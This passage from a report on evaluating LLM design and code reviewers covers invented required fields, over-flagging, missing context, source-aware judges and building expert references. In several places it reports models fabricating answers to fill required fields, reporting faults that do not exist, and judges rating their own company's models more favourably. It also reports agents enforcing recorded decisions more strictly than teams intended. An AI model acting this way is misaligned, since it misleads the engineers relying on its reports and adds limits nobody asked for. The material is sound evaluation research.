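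This is an interpretation, since neither experiment reran Jin and Chen's prompts with only the order reversed, but another of their results supports it. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation agreed with its verdict, and the check flagged 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews. In 93% of these, GPT-4o had rejected a program and then described it as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly made the opposite error, approving a program and then describing a fault in 88% of its 147 contradictions.

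### Required fields and surplus answers

Review software often needs answers that another program can read, so developers make the model fill in a form with named fields, usually in JSON. A required field may lead the model to invent something to put there.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions that the input could not answer, and varied only the response format. One question was about the mood of the replies to a social media post that showed 12,400 likes but no replies. When GPT-5.5 answered in free text, it pointed out 98% of the time that there were no replies to judge. When it had to fill in a JSON form with a required field for the mood, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time.

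Models still invented answers when they had the option to give none. Usman gave five open models a form with a value that meant "no answer" and made sure the software would accept it. In 203 trials on the three fields that accounted for most of the invented answers, the models never chose that value. Telling the models not to infer a mood also failed in four of six cases.

*Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) studies a system that recommends engineering software from a list of 82 verified tools. When the models were not given the list, requiring JSON output raised the share of recommended tools that were not on it by 10.1 percentage points in one generation of models (including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and by 15.1 points in the next (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). The paper suggests that the mandatory fields for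 a tool's name and number created "slot-filling pressure", but it did not test this cause separately. An audit of the remaining cases found that most were real tools missing from the list, not inventions.

Neither experiment involved design review, but review forms can impose similar constraints. Usman found invented values in fields with a fixed set of choices and in lists with a minimum length. A review form that requires at least one finding per sheet leaves the model no truthful way to describe a sound schematic. A form that requires a severity for every pin has a similar flaw unless "no fault" is one of the choices.

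Even without a form, models tend to add more than the question needs. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, had Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 answer each of 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware code. Nineteen engineers compared the models' answers with the human answers that the askers had accepted. They marked 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, typically for offering several alternative solutions, compared with 4.4% of the human answers. They also found unnecessary background or summaries in 69.1% of the models' answers and 5.8% of the human ones.

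The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced them, but this alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The gaps show that the models' answers contained surplus material. That material may be true, so the gaps are only indirect evidence about false findings. A model that added surplus material to a design review would keep listing concerns after it had covered the real ones. Readers may not object to the surplus, since the engineers found the models' answers more readable in 58.3% of cases and the human answers more readable in 35.1%.

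### Is over-flagging a sensible choice?

A defender of strict reviewers can reply that false alarms cost far less than missed faults. Suppose an engineer spends half an hour, at a cost of $50, dismissing a false finding, and a missed fault leads to a $44,000 respin, the figure Qiao and Dick cite. Reporting a finding with probability p of being real is then worthwhile when p × 44,000 > (1 − p) × 50, or when p exceeds about 0.1%. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a very low threshold. At these prices, a reviewer should report a finding that is 30% likely to be real.

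Jin and Chen accept part of this argument and call the choice of prompt "cost-sensitive". On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 43 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, while the number of bugs it missed fell from 4 to 0. The longest prompt therefore produced about 19 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught, in a test where half the programs were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, the same error rates would produce about 370. At $50 per false alarm, each extra bug caught would cost about $18,000, which is worth paying to avoid a respin but not a routine software patch.

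Strictness helps some models catch more bugs, but not all. With tracing before the verdict, GPT-4.1 made 45 fewer false rejections in Mahmud's test but missed 8 more bugs, and GPT-4.1 mini made 40 fewer and missed 13 more. A team most concerned about missed bugs could reasonably keep the stricter format for these two models. Gemma 4 31B made 26 fewer false rejections and missed no more bugs than before, so its earlier strictness had not helped it catch more. Strictness didn't help GPT-6 Astra in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment either, since it rejected correct and wrong implementations at almost the same rate.

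The calculation also assumes that engineers check the hundredth false alarm as carefully as the first. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer program, used to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), it closed the scheme permanently after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The project therefore lost a source of genuine reports too.

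High stakes justify reporting a doubt, but not presenting it as a fact. For the board with the 3.3 V signal, a reviewer could write "check whether this input has a diode to the supply". Checking this would take the engineer the same few minutes as checking a false claim that the limit is 2.3 V, but the engineer would know how much weight to give it. Some models provide no such guidance. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence in its verdict on 224 of Mahmud's 228 modules, and it was wrong on 48 of them.

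## What goes wrong when the reviewer is not shown the design's context?

The chip modules in Mahmud's test were self-contained. Most designs, however, belong to a larger project, and whether a choice is right often depends on facts outside the file under review. A reviewer without those facts can read the design correctly and still report a fault that isn't there.

### What a reviewer needs besides the design

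| Kind of context | What it tells the reviewer | Plausible wrong finding without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | what the design must achieve | "Two seconds is too long for start-up" (the requirement allows ten) |
| Purpose | what the design is for, and how finished it has to be | "This function needs error handling" (it is a prototype) |
| Operating conditions | the temperatures, loads and inputs the design will meet | "This part may fail above 70 °C" (the device stays in a cooled office) |
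| Interfaces | what the neighbouring parts guarantee | "This loop may load pages forever" (the server signals when to stop) |
| Earlier decisions | what the team has already considered or scheduled | "Open a ticket for this outdated library" (the ticket exists) |

The start-up and temperature examples are invented. The other three are real comments by CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews code changes on GitHub. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 of its comments to which developers had replied. The developers rejected 56.3% of them, for these reasons:

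| Reason for rejection | Share of 17,500 rejections |
|---|---|
| The reported problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen a simpler solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion lay outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| The team had already dealt with the point | 4.7% |

Deliberate trade-offs, scope and points already dealt with account for 38% of the rejections, and these reasons concern the project more than the code. The true share of context-related rejections may be higher, because the page-loading loop was classified under problems that did not exist. The figures are rough, since GPT-5.1 assigned almost all the labels, after agreeing substantially with human coders on a sample of 297, and only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments had received a reply.

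CodeRabbit already searches the project's code, past issues and earlier feedback, so access to them did not prevent these findings. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of rejections due to invalid suggestions fell, while the share due to deliberate trade-offs grew.

Some of the missing context was never written down. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. Of those asked about AI reviews, 32% said that at least half the time they saw comments that were wrong because the AI lacked unwritten project knowledge, and 28% said the same about missing code or documents outside the change. Many teams respond by documenting what they know, but this can backfire: one developer described AI agents that enforced recorded decisions more strictly than the team had intended.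 A useful record of a decision would therefore include how binding it is.

### Can a model infer the purpose?

Engineers often leave a design's purpose unstated because colleagues can infer it from the structure. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make this inference too, using 20 questions about product designs. An answer scored 0 if it was wrong, 0.5 if it was partly right, as a junior engineer's might be, and 1 if it matched a senior engineer's analysis. The researchers asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer.

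| Task | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer what the product is for | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Judge whether a system suits a use | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weigh trade-offs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Explain a design choice | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Reject absurd designs | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The models often fell back on generic reasoning about trade-offs between cost, performance and feasibility, which in a review would produce findings that take little account of the design's context. When given absurd designs, including some with overpowered motors, most models failed to object to solutions that would work technically but did not suit the task. Heesch and colleagues also noticed that the models seldom gave a plain "no" and tended instead to expand the use case, which led them to wrong answers.

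With about four questions per task, one answer can change a score by up to 0.25, so small differences between models mean little. All four models are also old, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can infer. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) reports near-expert performance by frontier models, including GPT-5, across nine engineering fields. Even so, a model can infer a design's purpose only if the design contains some sign of it.

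### When two designs look the same

Suppose the board with the 3.3 V signal and the 1.8 V chip that cannot tolerate it exists in two versions, and only one has a level translator, on a second sheet of the schematic. The first sheet is identical in both versions, so a reviewer that sees only that sheet cannot tell the correct board from the faulty one.

The consequence for error rates follows in a few steps. The reviewer's verdict can depend only on its input and its general knowledge, and both are the same for the two boards. It therefore calls each board faulty with the same probability, q. On the sound board this is a false rejection. On the faulty board, the reviewer wrongly approves with probability 1 − q. If it always gives a verdict, then for such pairs:

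false rejection rate + false acceptance rate = q + (1 − q) = 1

Flipping a coin gives the same total. A stricter prompt raises q, so the reviewer misses fewer faults but reports more false ones, and the total doesn't change. A stronger model cannot lower it either. General knowledge still has some value. If 95% of boards with this first sheet have a translator, a reviewer that always approves them will be right 95% of the time, but it will miss every faulty board.

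Cases like this are common in software security. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) give the example of a function that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. It crashes if that number is zero, but you can't tell from the function alone whether any caller passes zero. They found that more than 90% of functions in the most popular datasets for training and testing vulnerability detectors cannot be judged without such outside information. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed had detectors judge single functions, and many detectors scored well. A simple classifier given only word counts scored about as well, so the detectors had probably picked up accidental cues. A design reviewer that scores well on a test without context may be doing the same.

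Missing context also hides real faults. In an example from *VULPO* (2025), kernel code uses a value returned by another function without checking that it exists. Models such as Qwen3-4B consistently labeled the code safe. Once the prompt included the other function, which can return nothing when memory runs out, a model could identify the missing check as a defect.

A reviewer that lacks the design's context can abstain or make its finding conditional. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) takes the second approach, replacing the yes-or-no verdict with findings that depend on the surrounding code. For the board, the reviewer could write, "If nothing shifts the voltage between these two pins, the signal exceeds the input's limit."

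A reviewer that must choose from a fixed list of answers may have no way to answer that context is missing. *AI Reviews That Read Nothing* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a model that reads the release notes for each software update and answers "safe to apply", "needs attention" or "do not apply unattended". None of these answers meant "could not review". A script guessed where to find the notes, and for 34 of 100 packages it pointed to a repository that did not exist. When the notes were missing, the model answered "needs attention" and mentioned the problem only in the last section of its review. Mikhalev's fix was to check, before the review, that the repository exists and contains the version in use.

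### The same judge with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak measured how much worse a reviewing model, which they call a judge, performs without the source, meaning the material that the reviewed text had to respect. They used seven public datasets covering answers based on retrieved passages, news summaries, fact-checking, translation, question answering, instruction following and arithmetic. In the main comparison, the same judge reviewed the same text under the same prompt, with and without the source.

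In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replied that the retrieved passages did not include the cost. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues tested LLM judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the source, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The choice of judge made little difference on this test, although Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token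 as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The measure used on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people had marked the errors, was F1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The strongest judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it. The stronger models did better than the weaker ones once they could compare the answer with the source.

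Many of the errors caused by a missing source were false findings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries without the source article, it flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

The effect on recall is less certain. On RAGTruth, showing the judge the source raised recall from 65% to 91%, as scored by a small model that decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter text-matching rule, which counted any complaint that quoted the faulty words, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The judge scored so high without the source because it quoted so much of each answer.

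The source helped little on dialogues and on summaries of long documents, and it lowered recall by 7 points on English-to-German translations and by 11 points on English-to-Russian ones.

Checking an answer for internal contradictions could not replace checking it against the source, because an answer can be consistent and still contradict the passages it came from. On RAGTruth, the internal check cut false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall fell from 65% to 30%.

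### Which material helps

Extra source material reduced false alarms only when it was the right material. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source for a different item, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas with the correct source there were 7.5. The wrong source also raised recall from 61% to 76%, apparently because the judge flagged more text and hit some errors by chance. In a design review, the datasheet for a similar part could have the same effect.

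Burying the true source among ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering recall from 92% to 87%. The form of the source mattered too, as a test on 166 answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash showed:

| What the judge received | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences closest to each claim (11% of the source) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
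| The whole source in numbered sentences, with a citation required for every complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph linking claims to evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

Showing the reviewer only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall but slightly increased false alarms. Requiring citations was an easy way to reduce them.

Kumar and colleagues also included or omitted three inputs in every combination: the question, the source and a list of requirements that defined what counted as an error. The source accounted for the whole gain in recall, 32 points on average. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. This fits Jin and Chen's finding of invented requirements in code reviews, since a judge given a list should be less likely to invent its own. The analysis is exploratory because the researchers had predicted a different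 pattern, which included a fourth factor, and that prediction failed.

Partial context can make an LLM judge worse. On a set of factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20% of the correct answers when given only the answer, and 54% when given the question too. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and reject any other, but the two prompts also differed in wording.

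A sample of good work can mislead a judge in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had a correct, human-written summary. An article can be summarized well in many ways, and the judge seems to have treated differences from this summary as errors. When questions had a single right answer, supplying that answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Most design problems have several good solutions, so a judge that receives a manufacturer's example circuit may flag harmless departures from it.

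Having the judge restate a long document before reviewing a summary of it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

A small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another can serve as the judge instead of a large language model. Combined with a graph of claims and evidence, such a model found 92.7% of the errors in RAGTruth, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct summaries, which paraphrase their source.

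The material affects the model that writes the answers just as much. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45% of a set of questions correctly with no material, 95% with the right material and 20% with irrelevant material.

### When a model acts on the findings

A false finding does more harm if someone changes the design because of it. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B write 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 checkable constraints, such as a word limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the responses, the original models revised them, and a program counted the constraints met. They repeated the process with Llama 3.1 8B on 300 factual questions and 300 arithmetic problems.

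| After one round of revision | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Report from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Report from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Feedback from an automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the uninformed judge's reports were worse than no report. They led to about as many repairs as a bare request to revise (90 versus 98), but to 331 broken constraints instead of 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of other edits. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. Acting only on the judge's most serious complaint reduced the damage by about 60%.

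For the instruction task, the uninformed judge saw only the response, not the request. Few real reviewers know so little. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request without its detailed constraints, as a design reviewer might see the brief but not the interface specification. Acting on this judge's reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points.

Showing the judge some of the constraints prevented most of the harm. When it saw 63% of them, revision raised the share of constraints met by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points when it saw all of them.

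Giving the judge the source did not always help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the source, its reports did only about as well as a request to revise on the instruction task, and they slightly lowered the score on arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5's reports raised the scores on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points, when it had the source, and lowered all three when it did not.

### From text to engineering

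All of these tasks involve only text, and the evidence usually fits in a short document. A circuit board review, however, may depend on drawings, hundreds of datasheets and a standard, and finding the relevant 11% of that material is a large part of the work. Trials of retrieval and worked examples test this directly on engineering material.

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho wrote down their predictions before most of the runs. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met their numerical threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The gap between judges with and without the source appeared across the judges and most of the datasets, but the results did not match most of the specific quantities they had derived from theory. Engineers can therefore rely more on the direction of the main effect than on its size.

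Supplying the context is also not always enough. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Shefa, Salado and colleagues asked ten models to judge 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. The prompt described the problem and how the arm would operate. Three evaluators had agreed on the right answers for each requirement on nine quality criteria, which gave 117 judgments, about 30 of them faults. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the faults and flagged 11% of the sound items, so it reported about ten real faults and ten false ones. The highest share of faults found by any Anthropic model was 47%.

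The models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or that misstated the need behind them. A reviewer can find such faults only by comparing the requirement with the system's purpose. The prompt described this purpose in every run, so the experiment cannot show how much the description helped. The evaluators left out two other criteria, feasibility and verifiability, because the documents did not contain enough information to judge them.

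## How is an expert reference built, and what if the expert is wrong?

Mahmud used simulation to label the chip modules, and Shefa and colleagues had three evaluators label the space station requirements. Either kind of reference can contain mistakes, and a model that correctly answers a mislabeled item is marked wrong.

### What each source of truth can settle

| Source of truth | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
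|---|---|---|
| Physical test or simulation | what the design does under the conditions tried | other conditions, other samples of the same part, and whether anyone wants that behaviour |
| Datasheet or standard | what the manufacturer guarantees or the rules demand | whether the rule applies to this design, and errors in the document |
| Agreement among several experts | whether a choice suits its purpose, and how serious a fault is | faults that all of them overlook |
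| One expert's opinion | a provisional answer | how much the answer depends on the person |

The table runs roughly from strongest to weakest, but the order can change with the question. For questions about limits, the datasheet is stronger evidence than a test. For example, if a board sends 3.3 V to an input with a limit of 2.3 V, the chip might survive a test, but the wiring is still a fault because the manufacturer guarantees nothing above the limit and the next chip may fail. If the question is whether the finished board starts within ten seconds, timing it gives stronger evidence than any document.

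Simulation can verify less about a circuit board than about chip code. In *PCBSchemaGen*, Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write schematics as code and relied on datasheets, which they call the industry's ground truth, to check them. They ruled out SPICE, the standard simulator for analog circuits, because it takes the list of connections as given and models idealized parts, so it can't show that the designer picked the wrong chip or used the wrong pin.

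A reference built from datasheets can still contain reading errors. Zou and colleagues had an LLM assign a function to each pin from the datasheets, then compared its labels with engineers' labels for 482 pins. Before any corrections, the LLM's precision was 93% and its recall was 89%. Automatic checks and human spot checks raised both to 99%. A team that uses a model to extract its reference from datasheets should expect to make similar corrections.

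Experts, preferably several, need to judge the questions that neither a test nor a datasheet can settle, such as whether a prototype needs error handling or whether a cheaper part is good enough for a cooled office.

### Building the reference

A team that wants to test a reviewer on its own kind of design could proceed as follows:

1. Collect real designs, including sound ones. Without sound designs, nobody can measure false rejections. Real faults are preferable to injected ones, which Mahmud's reviewers missed less often.

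2. Find experts in that particular kind of design. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists check an LLM's answers about papers they had written themselves. One answer, about trials of a microphone array, left out the main early test. The scientist recognized an error in the order of events, while the developer of the question-answering system noted only that details were missing.

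3. Have each expert review alone, with the same documents that the model will get and without the model's output. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, advised evaluators to write their reports before comparing them, because people who work together may bias each other toward one way of looking at the design. An expert who has read the model's findings could be biased in the same way.

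4. Record each finding on a fixed form, with its location, the requirement or limit it concerns, the evidence and the severity. For the 3.3 V board, an entry would name the pin, the 2.3 V limit and the datasheet page. For severity, usability evaluators commonly use the scale that Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, describe, from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (must be fixed before release). The form also needs entries for "sound" and "cannot judge from these documents", or a justified abstention will count as an error.

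5. Measure how often the experts agree before they discuss anything. If they split on an item, the requirement may be ambiguous.

6. Settle disputes with a stronger source where there is one, such as a datasheet or a measurement. Otherwise ask another expert to decide, and mark whatever remains unresolved as open.

7. Keep the reference out of training data. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for problems whose solutions had never been published, and asked them not to publish the solutions soon.

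The last step is hard to guarantee. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that answers had leaked. One solution appeared in print after the experiments, and the problems are now public. A company that tests reviewers on its own unreleased designs has an advantage, as long as the model's supplier does not train on what the company submits.

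A fixed form can also improve the experts' own work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, then gave the list to ten other scientists. The list seemed to help them notice errors they had overlooked, especially subtle hallucinations and wrong citations. The answers were to questions about scientific papers, but an engineer who reviews a schematic without a form could overlook errors in the same way.

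### Why one expert is not enough

The best-known evidence on how much a single reviewer misses comes from usability research, where people inspect an interface and list its problems. Nielsen and Molich ran four such experiments with evaluators who were not usability experts.

| Interface | Evaluators | Known problems | Share found by one evaluator, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, an on-screen information service | 37 computer science students | 52 | 51% |
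| Mantel, a made-up telephone directory | 77 readers of a computer magazine | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a telephone banking service | 34 computer science students | 48 | 26% |
| Transport, a telephone service for bus routes | the same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

Nielsen and Molich then drew thousands of random groups from these evaluators and counted a problem as found if anyone in the group had reported it. Groups of five found between 55% and 90% of the problems, depending on the interface. Groups larger than about ten found few additional problems.

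On the hardest interface, five evaluators together found little more than half of the problems. If every problem were equally easy to spot and each evaluator had a 20% chance of finding it, five would find 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The actual figure is lower because several members of a group report the same obvious problems, while nearly everyone misses some of the others. For example, only 12% of the evaluators noticed that callers could reach some of the bus information only through the company's internal departments and not by bus number.

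Picking the best evaluator would not solve this. Students who did well on the banking service were only slightly more likely to do well on the bus service, and some of the weakest evaluators found problems the strongest missed.

Evaluators with more expertise find considerably more problems. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992), three groups judged a short telephone banking dialogue with 16 known problems. Novices found 22% on average, usability specialists 41%, and specialists who also knew telephone interfaces 60%. Two or three of these double specialists together found 81% to 90% of the problems, while three to five ordinary usability specialists together found 74% to 87%, and five novices together found 51%.

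Nielsen's own list had just 10 of the 16 problems, and he added the other six after reading the evaluators' reports. One of the six was that the menu read out each number before its function, so callers had to remember numbers they might not need. Among the double specialists, 71% noticed this, compared with 11% of the ordinary specialists.

The true coverage is probably lower than all these figures, because the list of known problems leaves out any that nobody reported. The interfaces were also small and are now decades old, so the percentages cannot be applied to circuit boards. More recent evaluators do not seem much more thorough. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, five experienced practitioners together found 57% and 63% of the known issues in two apps, fewer than GPT-4 did.

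An incomplete reference makes a good model look bad. Suppose a model reports every real fault in a design and nothing else. If the reference comes from one specialist who found 41% of the faults, only 41% of the model's findings will match it, so the model's precision will appear to be 41% instead of 100%. A finding that is missing from the reference therefore needs adjudication before it is counted as false. Adjudication is a second expert decision on whether the model invented the fault or the experts overlooked it.

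Pooling several experts' lists also brings in their mistakes. Nielsen and Molich saw few false findings and did not analyze them formally, but they noticed that a given false finding usually came from only one person. Keeping only findings that two experts share would remove most of these, but also many real faults that only one expert spotted. Pooling all the findings and having the whole group check each one is better. In the usability experiments, people readily accepted a real problem once someone pointed it out. Where a group can't agree, Nielsen and Molich suggest testing the interface with users.

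### A blind check of 300 schematics

Zou and colleagues used an expert to check their automatic checker, an ordinary program, not an LLM, that passes or fails a schematic according to rules about power, pins and common circuit patterns. The expert, a senior circuit-board designer with more than ten years' experience, judged 300 schematics that LLMs had generated. He or she had no part in building the checker or the tests.

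The designer saw the task, the code and the drawn schematic, but not the checker's verdict or the model's name. Zou and colleagues picked about 50 passed and 50 failed schematics at each of three levels of difficulty. If nearly all the designs had been sound, a checker that passed everything would have seemed reliable.

| | Expert: sound | Expert: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passed the schematic | 140 | 10 |
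| Checker failed the schematic | 4 | 146 |

The expert and the checker agreed on 286 of the 300 schematics (95.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 out of a possible 1. The expert found faults in 6.7% of the schematics the checker had passed (95% interval 3.7% to 11.8%) and approved 2.7% of those it had failed (1.0% to 6.7%). Zou and colleagues call these figures false acceptance and false rejection, but they divide by the number of schematics the checker passed or failed. By definition, the two rates are shares of the schematics the expert faulted and approved, respectively. Calculated that way, they are 6.4% and 2.8%, close to the reported figures only because the sample was balanced.

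Three of the four wrongly failed schematics did not pass an electrical check that was too strict. Other disagreements were about borderline designs, such as circuits with a reversed diode that work properly only at the specified switching frequency.

The protocol's one clear weakness is that it used a single expert designer. If the designer and the checker both missed a fault, the schematic counts as an agreement. No second designer judged the same schematics, so it is unclear how often two experts would have agreed. A checker that matches one expert 95% of the time may be as good as anyone could measure, or it may miss the same faults as that expert.

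Zou and colleagues also used the result to correct their main scores, subtracting 6.7 points from each. GPT-5.4's pass rate on one of their two test sets fell from 94.0% to 87.3%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 81.3% to 74.6%. They note that the models' ranking did not change, but it couldn't have, because they subtracted the same number from every score. The checker may have been more lenient toward some models' mistakes than others', but the sample, which averaged 15 schematics per model and test set, was too small to show this.

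A team could check the labels for an LLM reviewer in the same way, with two or three designers instead of one.

### When the reference is wrong

A chip module can fail its testbench even when its logic is correct. Mahmud's test originally had 120 pairs of modules. After running the models, Mahmud examined the modules that had failed by only a small margin and found six whose logic was equivalent to that of the correct version.

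Three of the six pairs contained an explicit delay, an instruction that affects only the simulation. Their outputs were right but arrived after the testbench had checked for them. The other three pairs differed only at the start of the simulation. One of these modules, which all 12 models had labeled correct, just passes its input to its output. It failed because 2 of 100 comparisons did not match.

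These six modules accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the models had apparently missed. With the wrong labels, the 12 models together seemed to accept 8% of the buggy modules, compared with 4% without them. Claude Haiku 5.5 had accepted all six, so its false acceptance rate appeared to be 8.3% when it was really 3.5%.

The wrong labels also created a false pattern. Ten of the buggy modules came from a fine-tuned code generator, and most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of its bugs, which suggested that the generator made mistakes reviewers could not detect. All of these apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. On the other seven, nine of the 12 models missed no bugs.

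The test still contains one error of the opposite kind. The supposedly correct module that all 12 models rejected produces a 0 where the specification's grid of required outputs has a 1, but it still passed its testbench.

In both cases, all 12 models contradicted the label and were right. An easy way to choose which labels to recheck first is to start with those that every model contradicts, though these labels aren't necessarily wrong, since the models can all make the same mistake. There may be more errors, because Mahmud did not run a formal equivalence check, which would include inputs that the testbenches don't cover.

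### When models outperform the experts

Some of the expert solutions in TheoPhysEval were wrong. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a solution from the physicist who contributed it, and tested five AI agents on the calculations. At first they marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's. With web access, Astra ended with 49 of 50 right, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 34.

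The grading key was also too narrow in places. An automated analysis after the final runs showed that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. The key now allows for the conventions the agents used.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in leading physics benchmarks, where frontier models already scored close to the maximum.

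A physics calculation is easier to correct than a design review because an expert can redo it and get a number. An engineer reading hundreds of pages of datasheets is also at least as likely to make a mistake as a physicist working on a familiar problem. As models improve, they make fewer real errors while the wrong labels remain, so a growing share of their apparent errors will be errors in the reference. If 3 of a reference's 100 labels are wrong and the model is right every time, the model will appear to make 3 errors, all of which are the experts' mistakes.

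The reference must therefore be open to correction, but the way a team looks for errors can bias the result. If it rechecks only the items on which its favourite model disagreed with the experts, corrections can only raise that model's score, and the team never finds the mistakes that the model and the experts share. Rechecking a random sample of the items on which they agreed would show how common those shared mistakes are. Items on which weaker models disagreed with the experts are also worth rechecking, because a weak model can be right where a strong one and the expert are both wrong.

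Every correction must then apply to every model. If two models gave the same right answer and only one gets credit, the comparison between them is invalid. Rescoring is simple if the team has kept all the responses. Mahmud released every response and reported results with and without the six faulty pairs, so readers can see how much the correction changed.

A model's explanation may be fluent and wrong, so when it disagrees with the reference, an adjudicator should go back to the datasheet, repeat the calculation or run a test before changing a label. Hiding which answer came from the model and which from the expert would help keep this decision fair. Using another model as the adjudicator risks bias. When Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the reviewers' explanations, both rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably.

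Some disputes have no answer that anyone can look up or calculate. If a model's review flags a part as too expensive for a prototype and two engineers disagree about it, a third vote would break the tie but wouldn't establish whether the part is too expensive. Scoring the item as an error would penalize the model for matching one side of a real disagreement, so the reference should list it as open for all models.

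## How are a model's findings scored against the reference?

Some evaluations of design advice rate its quality instead of counting errors. In *How Good is ChatGPT in Giving Advice on Your Visualization Design?*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2023) rated answers about charts from 1 to 5 on coverage, topicality, breadth, depth, clarity and actionability. They considered such ratings better suited to design than measures like accuracy, because design is complex problem-solving. Ratings are reasonable when there is no reference and many answers would be good. But a review can still get full marks for breadth and clarity when half the faults it reports are invented, so measuring how often a model hallucinates requires counting its findings.

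Scoring a review takes four steps: splitting it into individual findings, matching each finding to the reference, judging whether the unmatched ones are valid, and computing the rates.

### Splitting and matching

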